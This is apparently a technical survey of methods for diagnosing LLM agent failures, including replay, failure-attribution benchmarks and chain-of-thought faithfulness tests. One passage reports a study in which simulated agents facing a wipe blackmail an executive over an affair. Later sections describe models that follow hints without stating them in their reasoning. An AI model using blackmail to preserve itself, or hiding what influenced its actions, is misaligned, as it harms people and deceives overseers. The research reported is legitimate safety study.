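These labels all come from readers' judgments, not from changing a run and observing what the agent does next. A method could find the true influence and still be marked wrong because a reader preferred a more obvious explanation. For example, if a note about ratings and a customer's complaint both preceded a refund, an annotator might well choose the complaint even if the note prompted the refund. High agreement with the labels shows that a method finds what readers consider important. This is useful for directing an auditor's attention,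 but it is weaker evidence of influence.

The scores also leave out any influence an item had through the agent's earlier choices, because the rest of the run stays fixed. Without note 17, the agent might never have looked up the order, or might have asked the customer a question first. Leave-one-out deletes the note but keeps the lookup, so it measures only how the missing note affects the refund at step 4. To include the other effects, the investigator has to let the agent choose its own next steps from the changed point.

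## Testing an explanation by running the agent again

A replay starts the agent again from a recorded point. To test whether note 17 influenced the refund, an investigator would do the following:

1. Choose the restart point. Step 2 was the first model call that received the note, so the replay starts just before it.
2. Restore what the agent had at that moment: the prompt, the model and its settings, the tools, and the state of the order system and the memory store.
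3. Delete the note from the prompt, and from the memory store so that the agent can't retrieve it again. Change nothing else.
4. Let the agent continue until it stops, and record whether it requested a refund.
5. Repeat this many times, and equally many times with the note left in place. Then compare the two refund rates.

Starting at step 4 would be a weaker test, because the prompt would still contain whatever the model wrote at step 2 with the note in its prompt. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) found in *Thought Branches* that such text can carry an influence even when its source is removed. They gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, and selected reasoning that never mentioned the hint. They then copied the opening sentences of that reasoning into a prompt without the hint. In general, the more sentences they copied, the more often the model gave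 the hinted answer.

Replay also captures influence that passes through the agent's later choices. *Bridge Evidence* (Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee, 2026) studies an agent that searches Wikipedia. When asked for the political party of Hawaii's sixth governor, the agent first found a passage that named the governor, Linda Lingle, but not her party. It used her name in its next search and found the party there.

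Across 1,000 questions, the researchers deleted each document the agent had read, one at a time, and let the agent continue. About 36% of the 23,322 documents helped the agent, through a better next search, fewer turns or a better answer, but did not improve the answer of a model that read them alone. Any deletion can also change the agent's path for better or worse by luck, so some of these documents probably helped only by chance.

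### Three forms of replay

In *playback*, the software returns every recorded model response and tool result without running the model. Playback can show whether the record is complete and whether the ordinary code around the model still behaves as it did. It cannot show whether the prompt influenced the model, because the software returns the recorded refund request whatever the prompt contains.

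Chawla and Koul (2026), in *Chronicle*, encountered this limit in six recorded incidents, including one in which an agent used an order number as the amount of a refund. When they replayed every call, their test gave the same result for the faulty payment code and the corrected code, because neither version ran. When they replayed only the first model response and ran the tool live, the test distinguished the faulty code from the corrected code in all six incidents. They simulated the models and wrote the incidents and tests together, so the experiment demonstrates little beyond the mechanism.

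*Resampling from an unchanged prefix* means running the agent live from the restart point with nothing changed. The results estimate how likely the refund was, given what the agent had seen, and therefore how much the outcome depended on chance.

*Continuing after a change* can show whether the changed item influenced the outcome only if the results are compared with unchanged replays from the same point. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) builds this comparison into a test set in a simulated shop. A model proposes one replacement action for a failed run, and the agent continues from it five times. The researchers then subtract the success rate of five replays that keep the original action from the success rate of the five changed runs.

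Subtracting the success rate of unchanged replays makes a large difference. When Canale and Soulis restored failed runs at random steps and repeated the agent's own action, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded although nobody had corrected anything. The average was 3.5% when they restored the same runs just before the agent's first irreversible action, partly because they had selected runs that rarely recovered from there. The unchanged replays must therefore start at the same step as the changed ones.

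### What to save for a replay

| What to save | What could go wrong without it in the refund case |
|---|---|
| Full prompts, including instructions and tool descriptions | The model decides from a different text |
| Model version and settings | A provider's update changes the refund rate |
| Tool results, each with the call that produced it | A new lookup returns "delivered" instead of "in transit" |
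| Files and memory items, in their versions at the time | The memory store returns a rewritten note |
| Database state | The agent sees the first refund and refuses a second |
| Date and time | A parcel that was two days late is now two months late |
| The harness code and its stopping rule | The agent gets fewer steps than before |

*Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) recommends saving both the settings the developer requested and those the software sent to the provider, because the two can differ. It also recommends resetting any simulated systems between attempts, so that the second replay doesn't start with the refund from the first.

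Chawla and Koul point out that playing back a tool's recorded output is faithful only if that output depends on the recorded input alone, which isn't true of a tool that reads a clock or a database. An investigator can check much of the restoration before changing anything. Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, compare each request in the restored part of a run with the recorded one and stop at the first mismatch. Canale and Soulis rerun every earlier action and require each result to match exactly.

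### Why identical inputs can give different runs

Because a model samples each token, two runs from the same prompt can diverge at any point. Setting the temperature to zero removes most of this randomness, but the output of hosted models still varies. Providers process many customers' requests in batches, whose size depends on how busy the server is. The batch size can change the order in which the hardware adds rounded numbers, which slightly changes the result. If two tokens are almost equally likely, this small change can alter which one the model picks. The company Thinking Machines Lab, quoted in Willison (2025), considers varying server load the main reason hosted models give different answers to identical requests.

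Tools also add variation. Luan and colleagues describe a case in which a request to Wikipedia succeeded in the original run but returned a "too many requests" error during the replay.

Their experiments covered web tasks in three multi-agent frameworks, with the temperature at zero. They repeated 54 successful runs three times each, and 85 of the 162 new attempts failed. For failed runs, a full rerun reproduced the original failure in 68% of attempts, and restoring the recorded steps before the failure raised this to 81%. In one case, three replays with identical earlier steps produced three different unsupported answers.

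A successful rerun is therefore poor evidence that anyone has found the cause of the original failure. In another of their cases, the agent had to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve. On the rerun, it gave the accepted answer, 30%, but said it had relied on general weather patterns because it had not found the data.

### When the agent calls a tool that nobody recorded

Without note 17, the agent might query the courier's tracking system. It never did so in the original run, so no recorded result exists for that call. *Replayable Financial Agents* recommends an explicit rule for such calls, and the investigator has several options.

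The best source for a missing tool result is usually a working copy of the outside system, restored to its state at the time of the run. For a tool that only reads information, a live call may be acceptable if the information hasn't changed. A person can also write a plausible result, but the finding then depends on what that person wrote, so it is worth trying more than one version. If a continuation ends in an error because no result exists, the investigator should count it separately.

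Discarding those continuations can distort the comparison, since a new tool call is often a sign that the deletion changed the agent's behaviour. Suppose 4 of 20 replays without the note issue a refund, and 10 of the other 16 query the courier. Dropping those 10 would leave 4 refunds in 10 replays, so the refund rate without the note would appear to be 40% instead of 20%.

Some researchers have a model predict the outcome instead, which is weaker evidence than a replay. In *CausalFlow*, Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026) replaced single steps in failed runs and looked for replacements that led to success. They could run the changed steps on programming tasks, but on the other three sets of tasks they had a model predict the result. Those three sets account for 354 of the 555 repairs they count as validated (64%).

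### Counting refunds with and without the note

Suppose the investigator runs 20 replays in each condition. These figures are invented and separate from the log-probabilities used earlier. With the note, the agent issues a refund in 17 of 20 replays (85%), and without it in 4 of 20 (20%). The difference is 65 percentage points. An approximate 95% interval is

$$0.85 - 0.20 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.85 \times 0.15}{20} + \frac{0.20 \times 0.80}{20}} = 0.65 \pm 0.235$$

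or about 41 to 89 points. The formula is rough for samples this small, but the interval is far from zero, so the note very probably influenced the refund. It wasn't necessary, since the agent issued four refunds without it. The result applies only to this model with this prompt.

Replaying the task once with the note deleted would have proved little. If the agent issued no refund, the deletion might not be the reason, because the agent also issues no refund in about 15% of replays with the note. If the agent did issue a refund, the investigator might wrongly rule out the note as a cause, because the agent issues a refund in about 20% of replays without it.

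Trying several changes and accepting any success makes chance results more likely. Bonagiri and colleagues hold a step responsible if at least one of three replacements leads to success. If an agent recovers by luck in 20% of continuations, at least one of three will succeed 49% of the time, even if the replacements have no effect.

Detecting a smaller effect takes many more replays. If the true refund rates were 85% and 75%, the investigator would need about 120 replays in each condition before a typical interval for the difference excluded zero.

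### Causal Agent Replay

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) presents an open-source tool that performs such experiments on every step of a run. It treats the run as a *structural causal model*, in which each variable results from earlier ones through its own mechanism. The variables are the histories, actions and observations of the agent loop, plus a final outcome, which a user-supplied function scores between 0 and 1.

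At a given step, the software can redraw the action from the unchanged model, force a chosen action, replace a tool's result, edit the history, or switch to another model from that step onward. To compare steps, it keeps the actions before each one as recorded, redraws the action at that step, and lets the agent continue many times. It reports how much less often the bad outcome occurs, with a confidence interval.

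Redrawing an early step also redraws every decision after it. A replay from step 2 of the refund run gives the model a new chance to decline the refund at step 4, so step 2 can appear important even if the order lookup made no difference. Shah therefore picks the latest step whose interval excludes zero and calls it the *point of commitment*. In the refund run this would probably be step 4, since redrawing the final message at step 6 can't undo the payment.

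The rule finds decisions that could have gone differently, but it can miss what influenced them. If the note had made the refund certain, redrawing step 4 would produce a refund every time, and the rule would select no step. Deleting the note, one of the tool's history edits, could still reveal its influence. The step the rule selects also depends on the number of replays, because with enough of them a later step with a tiny effect can become the point of commitment.

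Some failures happen only if two steps both go wrong. If the software regenerates one step at a time and keeps the other as recorded, each step looks fully responsible, because correcting either one prevents the failure. Shah divides the responsibility between the steps using the Shapley value, estimated from random orders of the steps.

Shah tested both methods on small artificial models with known causes. In a model with three steps, the point-of-commitment rule found the decisive middle step. In a model where two steps had to fail together, the Shapley estimates were 0.44 and 0.45 for those steps and about 0 for a third. The estimates added up to 0.909, and the true total was 0.91. These tests confirm that the methods work when their assumptions hold, but they don't show how often the tool finds the right step in a real agent's run. The paper's demonstrations use imitation tools with no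 outside effects.

### Resampling a model's reasoning before it acts

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea within a single model response. They took 20 solutions that a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model wrote for hard mathematics problems. At each sentence they generated 100 continuations, and compared the final answers reached after the original sentence with those reached after a replacement that meant something different. Sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt about earlier work changed the answer more than sentences that did calculations, which often follow from a plan the model has already chosen.

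Macar and colleagues applied resampling to a decision by a simulated agent. In the scenario, a model that manages a company's email reads that an executive will wipe the model that afternoon. It learns from other emails that the executive is having an affair. The researchers took 20 responses from each of four models, all of which led to blackmail, and generated 100 continuations per sentence. A model often repeats a deleted idea later, so they resampled until the idea stayed out of the rest of the reasoning.

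Sentences about self-preservation, such as a statement that the model's survival came first, had almost no effect on what the model did. Removing them changed the distribution of outcomes by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003, where 0 means no change. They were also the easiest sentences to remove. Planning sentences had larger effects, but in some of them the model was already proposing the blackmail, so their influence is less surprising.

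Macar and colleagues suggest that the statements about survival were more like justifications added afterwards than causes. They also warn that their method can't reveal the computation inside the model. The emails announcing the wipe stayed in the prompt throughout, so the experiment tested the effect of the sentences about survival, not the effect of the threat. Replays without those emails would test whether the threat influenced the blackmail.

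### Cost, real payments and withdrawn models

Replaying a short run uses few tokens. The three model calls in the refund run used about 4,000 input tokens, so 40 replays would use roughly 160,000. Forty replays of OpenAI's example session with three agents would use about 10 million tokens in total. Resampling every sentence takes far more computation. The average solution in *Thought Anchors* has 144 sentences, so generating 100 continuations for each sentence would require about 14,400 continuations. Macar and colleagues name cost as their method's main limitation and consider it better suited to later analysis than to live monitoring. To save money, an investigator can use attribution scores or the provenance graph to choose a few candidates and replay only those.

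If the 40 replays in the example were connected to the real payment system, they would issue 21 refunds. For destructive tools, Chawla and Koul recommend a sandbox, an isolated copy where actions have no outside effect. The investigator can answer the refund question without a working payment tool by stopping each replay when the model requests a refund. Testing what the agent does after the request requires a realistic response from the sandbox.

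A provider can also update or withdraw the model, and replays with its successor show only how the successor behaves. Canale and Soulis note that developers can keep a fixed copy of a model with public weights, but not of one they reach only through a provider. They obtained 66% of their failed runs from agents using open-weight models. For other models, the main protection is to run the replays soon after the incident. Playback is still possible after the model changes because it needs only stored responses. *PACE* (2026) stores model responses for playback. It labels any replay that calls the model again a "non-deterministic replication" and reports it separately.

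### Edits that create situations the agent would never meet

Replaying a run with edits can put a model in an unnatural context, as computing attribution scores can. Macar and colleagues tested this by inserting sentences of doubt or ethical concern into the reasoning that preceded blackmail. Sentences that were handwritten or copied from other contexts usually changed the blackmail rate very little, while sentences the model generated at that point had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated blackmail. An investigator who used only handwritten edits could therefore underestimate how much an idea influences the model.

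For a memory item, the natural alternative is something the memory store could have returned. The shop could restore the store to its state before the clean-up job, so that the agent receives notes 9 and 12, which both mention lost parcels, instead of note 17. If refunds for delayed parcels then became rare, the shop would know that the merge had caused them. Deleting note 17 would instead test how the agent behaves with no memory of refunds at all.

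*Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) describes a further difficulty, found in agents that operate websites. An edit sent the agent down a different path within one step, so the original and changed runs no longer matched step by step. This is a serious problem for comparing a model's internal activity between runs, but less of one for counting refunds, which requires only the outcome of each run. The paper also found that removing an item from the list of available actions didn't change the agent's choice if the item still appeared in its history, so a replay has to remove every copy.

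## Finding the step where a failed run went wrong

A developer can use replay to test a suspected step, but a failed run may have a hundred steps, and testing them all would take many replays. *Failure attribution* means identifying the agent and the step responsible for a failed run. Most methods use the trace to pick one candidate step, which a developer can then test.

### Two definitions of the responsible step

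Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, look for the earliest error whose correction would have made the run succeed. Let $Z(\tau)$ be 1 if the run $\tau$ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let $\tau^{(t)}$ be the same run with the action at step $t$ corrected. For a failed run, the responsible step is

$$t^* = \min\{\,t : Z(\tau^{(t)}) = 0\,\}$$

and the responsible agent is the one that acted at that step.

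Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, look instead for the earliest step after which failure was inevitable. If $\tau_{\le t}$ is the run up to and including step $t$, then

$$t^* = \min\{\,t : \text{every feasible continuation of } \tau_{\le t} \text{ fails}\,\}$$

Suppose the shop replaces its service agent with a team of agents, and counts any refund that breaks its rule as a failure:

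1. The order agent reads "delayed, in transit" and reports that the parcel is lost.
2. The planning agent requests a refund.
3. The checking agent, whose job is to compare every request with the order record, approves it.
4. The payment agent issues the refund.

If the order agent had reported the status correctly, there would have been no refund, so the run went wrong at step 1 under Zhang and colleagues' definition. But the run could still have succeeded after step 1, because the checking agent could have refused the request, so Chen and colleagues would choose step 3.

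The first definition concerns only influence, while the second also depends on what each agent was supposed to do. A language model can recover by luck from almost any mistake. When Canale and Soulis restarted failed runs at random steps, more than a quarter of the continuations succeeded with nothing corrected. Failure would therefore seldom be literally inevitable before the very end. Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by considering which component was supposed to catch the error, and they define the responsible step as the one where that component failed to catch it.

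The first definition is also ambiguous about what happens after the corrected step. Zhang and colleagues adjust the later actions "to ensure correctness". If that also removes later mistakes, an early mistake qualifies even when the agents recovered from it and failed for another reason. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) uses the same benchmark but lets the later steps follow from the correction. The early mistake would then not qualify, because the later one would still make the run fail.

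This affects how people label real runs. In one log, a team of agents had to find information in a PDF, but its web-browsing agent could not access the file. Zhang and colleagues attribute the run's failure to that agent, at step 3. In *AgentRx*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) look for the earliest failure from which the agents do not recover. They point out that the coordinating agent got around the access problem by switching to a file-reading agent. The file-reading agent later tried to open a file at a path that didn't exist, and they attribute the run's failure to that agent, at step 33.

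### The Who&When benchmark

Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark called Who&When from 184 failed runs by 127 agent systems. The systems were trying to answer questions from GAIA and from AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks. An algorithm assembled 126 of the systems, creating a team of agents for each question. Researchers designed the other, a five-agent team called Magentic-One, by hand. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the failures, about 27 minutes per run.

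The researchers then had a language model act as judge in three ways:

- **All at once.** The judge receives the question and the whole log, and names an agent and a step.
- **Step by step.** The judge reads the log from the beginning and decides at each step whether it contains a mistake. It stops at the first step it considers wrong.
- **Binary search.** The judge decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then does the same with that half, until one step is left. A log of 64 steps takes six decisions, and a single wrong decision rules out the right step for good.

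With GPT-4o as the judge, and with the correct answer to the question available to it, the results were:

| Method | Right agent: generated teams | Right agent: Magentic-One | Right step: generated teams | Right step: Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 29.1% | 12.0% | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| All at once | 54.3% | 55.2% | 12.5% | 5.3% |
| Step by step | 35.2% | 34.5% | 25.5% | 7.0% |
| Binary search | 44.1% | 51.7% | 24.0% | 6.9% |

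Reading the whole log at once was the best way to find the agent at fault, but it was worse than chance at finding the step in the generated teams' logs. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the whole conversation helps a judge compare agents, but that models struggle to find one detail in a long text. In their summary, they credit "the best method" with 53.5% accuracy for agents and 14.2% for steps. Both figures are averages over tests with and without the correct answer, and they come from different methods. The agent figure is from reading the log all at once, and the step figure is from reading it step by step.

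All three methods did much worse on long logs, finding almost none of the responsible steps in Magentic-One logs of 93 to 130 steps. They did better when an approximate answer was enough. Reading the whole log at once came within five steps of the labeled step in 43% of Magentic-One's runs. All three methods also correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the most frequent source of failure, which may be all a developer needs to decide which agent to improve first.

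Zhang and colleagues also combined two methods, first identifying the agent at fault from the whole log and then checking only that agent's steps. This raised step accuracy on Magentic-One to 12.3%, but used about 149,000 tokens per run, compared with 17,000 for reading the whole log at once.

These scores are now mainly of historical interest because the judges were models from 2024 and early 2025. Researchers have since changed what the judge can read, given it extra evidence, or replaced it with a model trained for the task.

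### What full traces add

The logs in Who&When contain what the agents wrote but not the prompts they received. Suppose a writing agent gives a wrong date. A reader who sees only its output can't tell whether the agent ignored the right date or never received it because of an earlier mistake. Chen and colleagues estimate that in at least 21% of the Who&When failures, developers could not reliably identify the responsible step from such logs.

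Their own benchmark, TraceElephant, has 220 failed runs with full traces. The runs come from Magentic-One, from teams that the same algorithm assembled, and from SWE-Agent, a single coding agent whose functional parts count as components. Chen and colleagues removed parts of the trace to measure what each contributed. The judge here is a GPT-4o agent that can look up the input and output of any step:

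| What the judge could read | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 66% | 30% |
| Everything except the task and system description | 57% | 23% |
| Everything except the agents' inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |

The paper reports that full traces improved step accuracy by a relative 76%, or 13 percentage points. Even with full traces, the judge named the wrong step in 70% of runs. But the inputs clearly matter, and OpenTelemetry's conventions leave them out by default.

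The ranking of methods also reversed between Who&When and TraceElephant. On TraceElephant, reading the whole trace at once found the right step in 28% of runs, while reading it step by step did so in only 17%. Chen and colleagues suggest that the step-by-step prompts became too long towards the end of these longer traces. This explanation is incomplete, since the all-at-once prompt also contains the whole trace. A developer can't assume that the method that did best on one benchmark will be best for another system's traces.

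Early mistakes were especially hard to find in Magentic-One's runs. The judge identified 8% of the responsible steps that came early in a run and 52% of those that came late. A bad plan can look reasonable until a later step depends on it, whereas a failed download is visible at once.

### Automatic checks, error propagation and trained models

AgentRx, a system by Barke and colleagues, gives the judge a list of violated checks as evidence. A language model writes the checks based on the tool descriptions, any business rules, and the run so far. For example, if an agent tells a customer that there are 11 T-shirt options, a check counts the options in the tool's response. Software or a language model then evaluates each check wherever it applies.

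They tested AgentRx on 170 failed runs. To make the comparison fair, they changed the Who&When prompt to request the first unrecoverable failure. Within each row of this table, the runs and the target are therefore the same, and the figures are the share of runs in which the method found the right step:

| Runs | Adapted Who&When method | GPT-5 judge without AgentRx's evidence | Best version of AgentRx |
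|---|---|---|---|
| Retail customer service (39) | 18.8% | 29.9% | 42.7% |
| Cloud-service incidents (42) | 64.3% | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| Sample from earlier benchmarks (45) | 32.6% | 51.9% | 61.5% |

Much of the improvement over Who&When comes from the judge and its prompt. The checks clearly help with retail service, which has written policies to check against. For cloud incidents, the best version used only a list of questions about types of fault, without the checks. Half of those runs had three steps or fewer. On the remaining 44 runs, all from Magentic-One, AgentRx raised step accuracy only from 32.6% to 36.4%.

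Checks can also mislead. In one run, the coordinating agent wrongly believed that a PDF had been downloaded and planned around it. Much later, at step 51, a safety filter blocked the run, and the judge attributed the failure to the block rather than to the earlier, decisive mistake.

Separating mistakes from their later symptoms is the aim of Liao and colleagues. Their method has five stages:

1. It finds the step where the failure became visible, usually the wrong final answer.
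2. It builds a graph of which steps used information from which earlier steps.
3. It traces back through the graph from the failure, then goes forward again through the steps it found, marking where an error entered, which steps passed it on and whether anyone corrected it. It separately looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without progress.
4. It keeps at most four candidates, up to two from the marked steps and up to two from the loops.
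5. A language model judges whether repairing each candidate would have rescued the run, and chooses one.

On Who&When, with the original target, this method raised the best step accuracy by 3.45 percentage points for Magentic-One and 4.40 for the generated teams. Most of the published Magentic-One percentages fit a set of 58 runs, in which 3.45 points would be two runs. The method also has fixed rules for dividing blame, for example between the agent that wrote a plan and the agent that carried it out. Such rules can improve agreement with the annotators without finding more causes. Nobody reran the agents, so the claim that a repair would have made a run succeed is the language model's prediction.

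*ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026) trains a model specifically for failure attribution. The model represents each step as a list of numbers and combines it with the lists for neighbouring steps. It treats earlier and later neighbours differently, because earlier steps help show whether a step was wrong and later ones show its consequences. It then adds information about the agent's role and behaviour, and estimates the probability that each step and each agent is at fault.

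On a dataset called TracerTraj, ASCon found the right step in 63.3% of runs. StepFinder, an earlier trained model, found it in 52.7%. The all-at-once method found it in 20.5%, and the step-by-step method in 22.4%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much newer model than GPT-4o, reached 32.7%. Training therefore makes a large difference on this dataset. Some of that difference may come from learning where the dataset's errors tend to occur, as AgentTrace did with planted bugs. Jiang and colleagues also report that ASCon's output improved the step accuracy of prompted models by at least 12.5% on data from outside ASCon's training domain.

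These results show progress within each benchmark, but they can't be combined into one ranking because ASCon's 63.3% and the 30% on TraceElephant come from different runs and labels.

*Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) reports that using a stronger judge, GPT-5.1, did not consistently improve accuracy across methods either. In many of the predictions the researchers reviewed, the judge picked a later step in the same chain of events as the labelled one, such as a verification or the submission of the answer. In the shop example, this would mean picking the checking agent when the labelled one is the order agent. Some of the measured error is therefore disagreement about which step to look for.

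### Rubrics for kinds of fault

A developer with many failed runs may first want to know which kinds of fault are associated with failure. Chaduvula and colleagues studied this using *rubrics*, which are written standards for judging a run. Their six rubrics cover whether the agent pursued the user's goal, kept to a plan, chose suitable tools, used them correctly, tracked the task's state consistently, and recovered from errors. GPT-5 read each trace and marked each rubric as satisfied or violated, without being told whether the run had succeeded.

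The judge found inconsistent state tracking in 52.6% of the airline-booking agent's failed runs and 19.4% of its successful ones. For instance, an agent might cancel a flight and then keep planning as though the customer were still booked on it. Runs with this fault succeeded 37.5% of the time, compared with 73.5% for runs without it.

This is an association, and Chaduvula and colleagues describe their conclusions as primarily correlational. A complicated booking could make an agent both lose track and fail. The judge might also recognize from the trace that a run was going badly and then mark more faults.

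The sample is also small. The percentages fit 10 of 19 failed runs and 6 of 31 successful ones, although the paper elsewhere counts 22 failures and 28 successes. The first set of counts gives an approximate 95% interval of 7 to 60 percentage points for the difference, which was the largest among six rubrics. On AssistantBench, the fault was slightly less common in failed runs than in successful ones, but only two runs there succeeded, so that comparison is weak evidence.

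Such figures need careful interpretation. For example, the airline agent's successful runs had more violations of the rubric for correct tool use than its failed runs, 45% against 32%. Chaduvula and colleagues suggest that these were minor errors the agent could recover from.

To test whether poor state tracking causes failures, a developer could correct the agent's understanding of the booking at the point where it first went wrong, then compare replays with and without the correction. Someone has to find that point in the trace, because a score for the whole run doesn't show where it is.

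### Whether a failure has one responsible step

Many failures have several defensible causes. The annotators for AgentRx marked every failure they could find before choosing a responsible step. They found 295 failures in the 44 Magentic-One runs, almost seven per run on average, and 68% of these runs had at least two. *Diagnosing with Insights* also reports that some runs in its data have several plausible failure points.

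Experts also differ when they label runs. The three annotators for Who&When were unsure about 15–30% of their labels. Before any discussion, agreement on the step among TraceElephant's annotators was 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. In both projects, the annotators then talked until they agreed on one answer for every run. Their consensus makes the labels consistent but doesn't show that the rejected answers were wrong.

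When a failure needs two mistakes, Shah's tool can divide the responsibility between them, but a single label can't. The wrong refund required both the misreading and the missed check, so picking one as the responsible step requires a convention. In other runs, either of two mistakes would be enough to cause the failure. If an agent books a flight on the wrong date from the wrong airport, correcting only the date or only the airport still leaves a useless ticket. If the run continues from each correction with no further changes, neither correction alone prevents the failure, and the definition from Zhang and colleagues identifies no responsible step.

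The researchers still choose one step for practical reasons. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that several errors in a run may qualify, and treat the earliest as the principal cause. They want attribution to help developers find the part of a system to improve. Barke and colleagues want to show developers where a run first became unrecoverable, since later failures may only be consequences. A single label also makes scoring simple, because a prediction either matches it or doesn't. But Zhang and colleagues also say that annotators selected the most severe mistakes, which may not be the earliest.

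One label per run is a reasonable way to compare methods that have the same target, but a poor guide to repairs. The shop might gain more from improving its checking agent, which could also catch other agents' errors, than from correcting the agent that misread the order. The AgentRx dataset is more useful for choosing repairs because it lists all the failures as well as the chosen step.

### From a suspected step to a tested fix

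For the wrong refund, a developer could proceed as follows:

1. Read the steps around the one that the method named, with the inputs each agent received. A prediction that misses the exact step is often close to it.
2. For each suspect, write down what the agent should have produced from those inputs. If the inputs were already wrong or incomplete, look further back.
3. Put the corrected output into the run and replay it from there, alongside unchanged replays.
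4. Change the system so that it produces the right output without help. The shop could have the order tool return a separate "lost: yes/no" field, or require the checking agent to quote the order status before it approves a refund.
5. Replay the failed run with that change, then other failed runs of the same kind and a sample of successful ones. A stricter checking agent might also refuse refunds for parcels that really are lost.

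The replay in step 3 can show that the mistake mattered, but it isn't yet a fix, because nobody will be there to correct the agent next time.

Chen and colleagues automated part of this process. For up to three suspected steps, their software changes the request to the agent to steer it away from the suspected mistake, then checks whether the next three steps improve. This raised step accuracy on TraceElephant modestly, from 30.3% to 33.3%. However, changing the request can make an agent behave better even at a step that didn't cause the failure.

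They stopped after three steps because correcting a mistake often did not rescue the whole task. In their experience, many failures came from the system's design, so the agents could go wrong again later. A developer therefore has to let the replays finish before concluding that a change works. If the task still fails after the developer has corrected each suspected step, the next thing to examine is how the system divides the work and what information each agent receives.

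## The agent's stated reasons and reports built from the trace

After a developer has found and tested the step that caused a wrong refund, someone still has to explain the run to the shop's owner or the customer. They can use the reasons the model wrote down while it worked, or a report that software generates afterwards from the recorded steps.

### What a stated reason is evidence of

Suppose that at step 4 of the refund run, just before requesting the refund, the model wrote, "The parcel is late, so a refund is fair compensation." This is the model's *stated reasoning*, which researchers often call its chain of thought. The log shows that the model gave the delay as its reason, but it doesn't record the model's computation, so it can't show whether the delay actually led to the request.

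The sentence may still have influenced the refund, since a model's earlier text is part of the context for the tool call that follows. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) tests this with an agent that can move log files, some of them locked. The researchers built pairs of histories that differed in whether a file was locked, then gave the model, in each history, the reasoning it had written for the other. With its own reasoning, one model moved the file in 4 locked cases and 37 unlocked ones. With the swapped reasoning, it moved the file in 39 locked cases and 4 unlocked ones. The effect was much smaller in a second model, which moved the file in 7 locked cases and 12 unlocked ones with its own reasoning, and in 12 locked cases and 7 unlocked ones with the swapped reasoning.

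The sentence about the delay may still be an incorrect explanation. Note 17 may have led the model to write it, or the refund may have been likely whatever the model wrote, just as blackmail remained likely in the replays that removed statements about survival. According to *Verify Before You Commit* (2026), an agent's plans and its reasons for using a tool may be plausible justifications that do not determine the outcome. It adds that agents can store such reasoning in memory, where it may mislead later runs.

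*Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, questions the assumption that a model's written reasoning should mention everything that influenced its answer. The reasoning helps the model reach an answer, and listing every influence may not help with that.

### Planting a cue and looking for it in the text

Lanham, Chen and colleagues, in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, asked whether stated reasoning is a faithful explanation of the process by which a model reaches its answer. A common way to test this is to add an influence on purpose:

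1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a cue in the prompt, such as a hint that points to a wrong answer.
3. If the model switches to the hinted answer, check whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

Comparing the two answers gives the researcher evidence of the hint's influence without relying on the model's own account. If the model switched answers because of the hint and didn't mention it, the test counts the reasoning as unfaithful.

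In the best-known work, from 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with hints towards wrong answers. *Reasoning for No Reason*, a news report on the study, describes models that followed the hints but frequently left them out of their reasoning. According to *Mind the GAP* (2026), the reasoning mentioned under 20% of the hints the models used. Those models are now old, and *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a test of more recent ones, found that they were more faithful about incorrect hints than correct ones. Results with correct hints are harder to interpret because a model can reach the same answer without using the hint.

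*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) warns against relying on such tests alone. It argues that the tests confuse incomplete reasoning with unfaithful reasoning, since a few sentences can't describe everything in a model's computation. In some models, more than half of the flagged reasoning counted as faithful by other measures. Giving the models more tokens raised the share of reasoning that mentioned the hint, to as much as 90% in some settings.

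Zaman and Srivastava also found that a hint the model never mentioned could change the answer by changing what the model wrote. The note about ratings could have worked this way, by leading the model to write more about the delay. The sentence about compensation would then be part of how the note led to the refund, but someone reading it would not learn about the note. If an item is missing from the reasoning, that is therefore only weak evidence that it had no influence.

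*Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (2025) measures the model's confidence in its final answer as the reasoning proceeds, to distinguish reasoning that guides the model to its answer from reasoning that only rationalizes an answer it had already reached. Confidence that is high from the first sentence and stays flat suggests rationalization.

### Cues that reach an agent through a tool

Most cue tests put the cue in the user's message, but agents get much of their information from tools and memory. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 scenarios, such as a county board's vote on resettling refugees, and gave 15 open-weight models a cue about the user's leanings, either in the user's message or in a tool result. The cue was either a plain summary of the user's preference or raw material, such as emails, from which the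 model had to infer that preference.

They also set a stricter standard than a mention. A model can note that the user is conservative and then argue the conservative side without ever writing that it is doing so for that reason. Gema and colleagues therefore looked for an explicit decision to tailor the answer. If $F$ is the share of answers that follow the cue, and $V$ is the share of those answers whose reasoning records the decision, then the share of all answers that follow the cue without recording it is

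$$U = F(1 - V)$$

For example, if half of the answers follow the cue and 40% of those record the decision, $U$ is 0.3.

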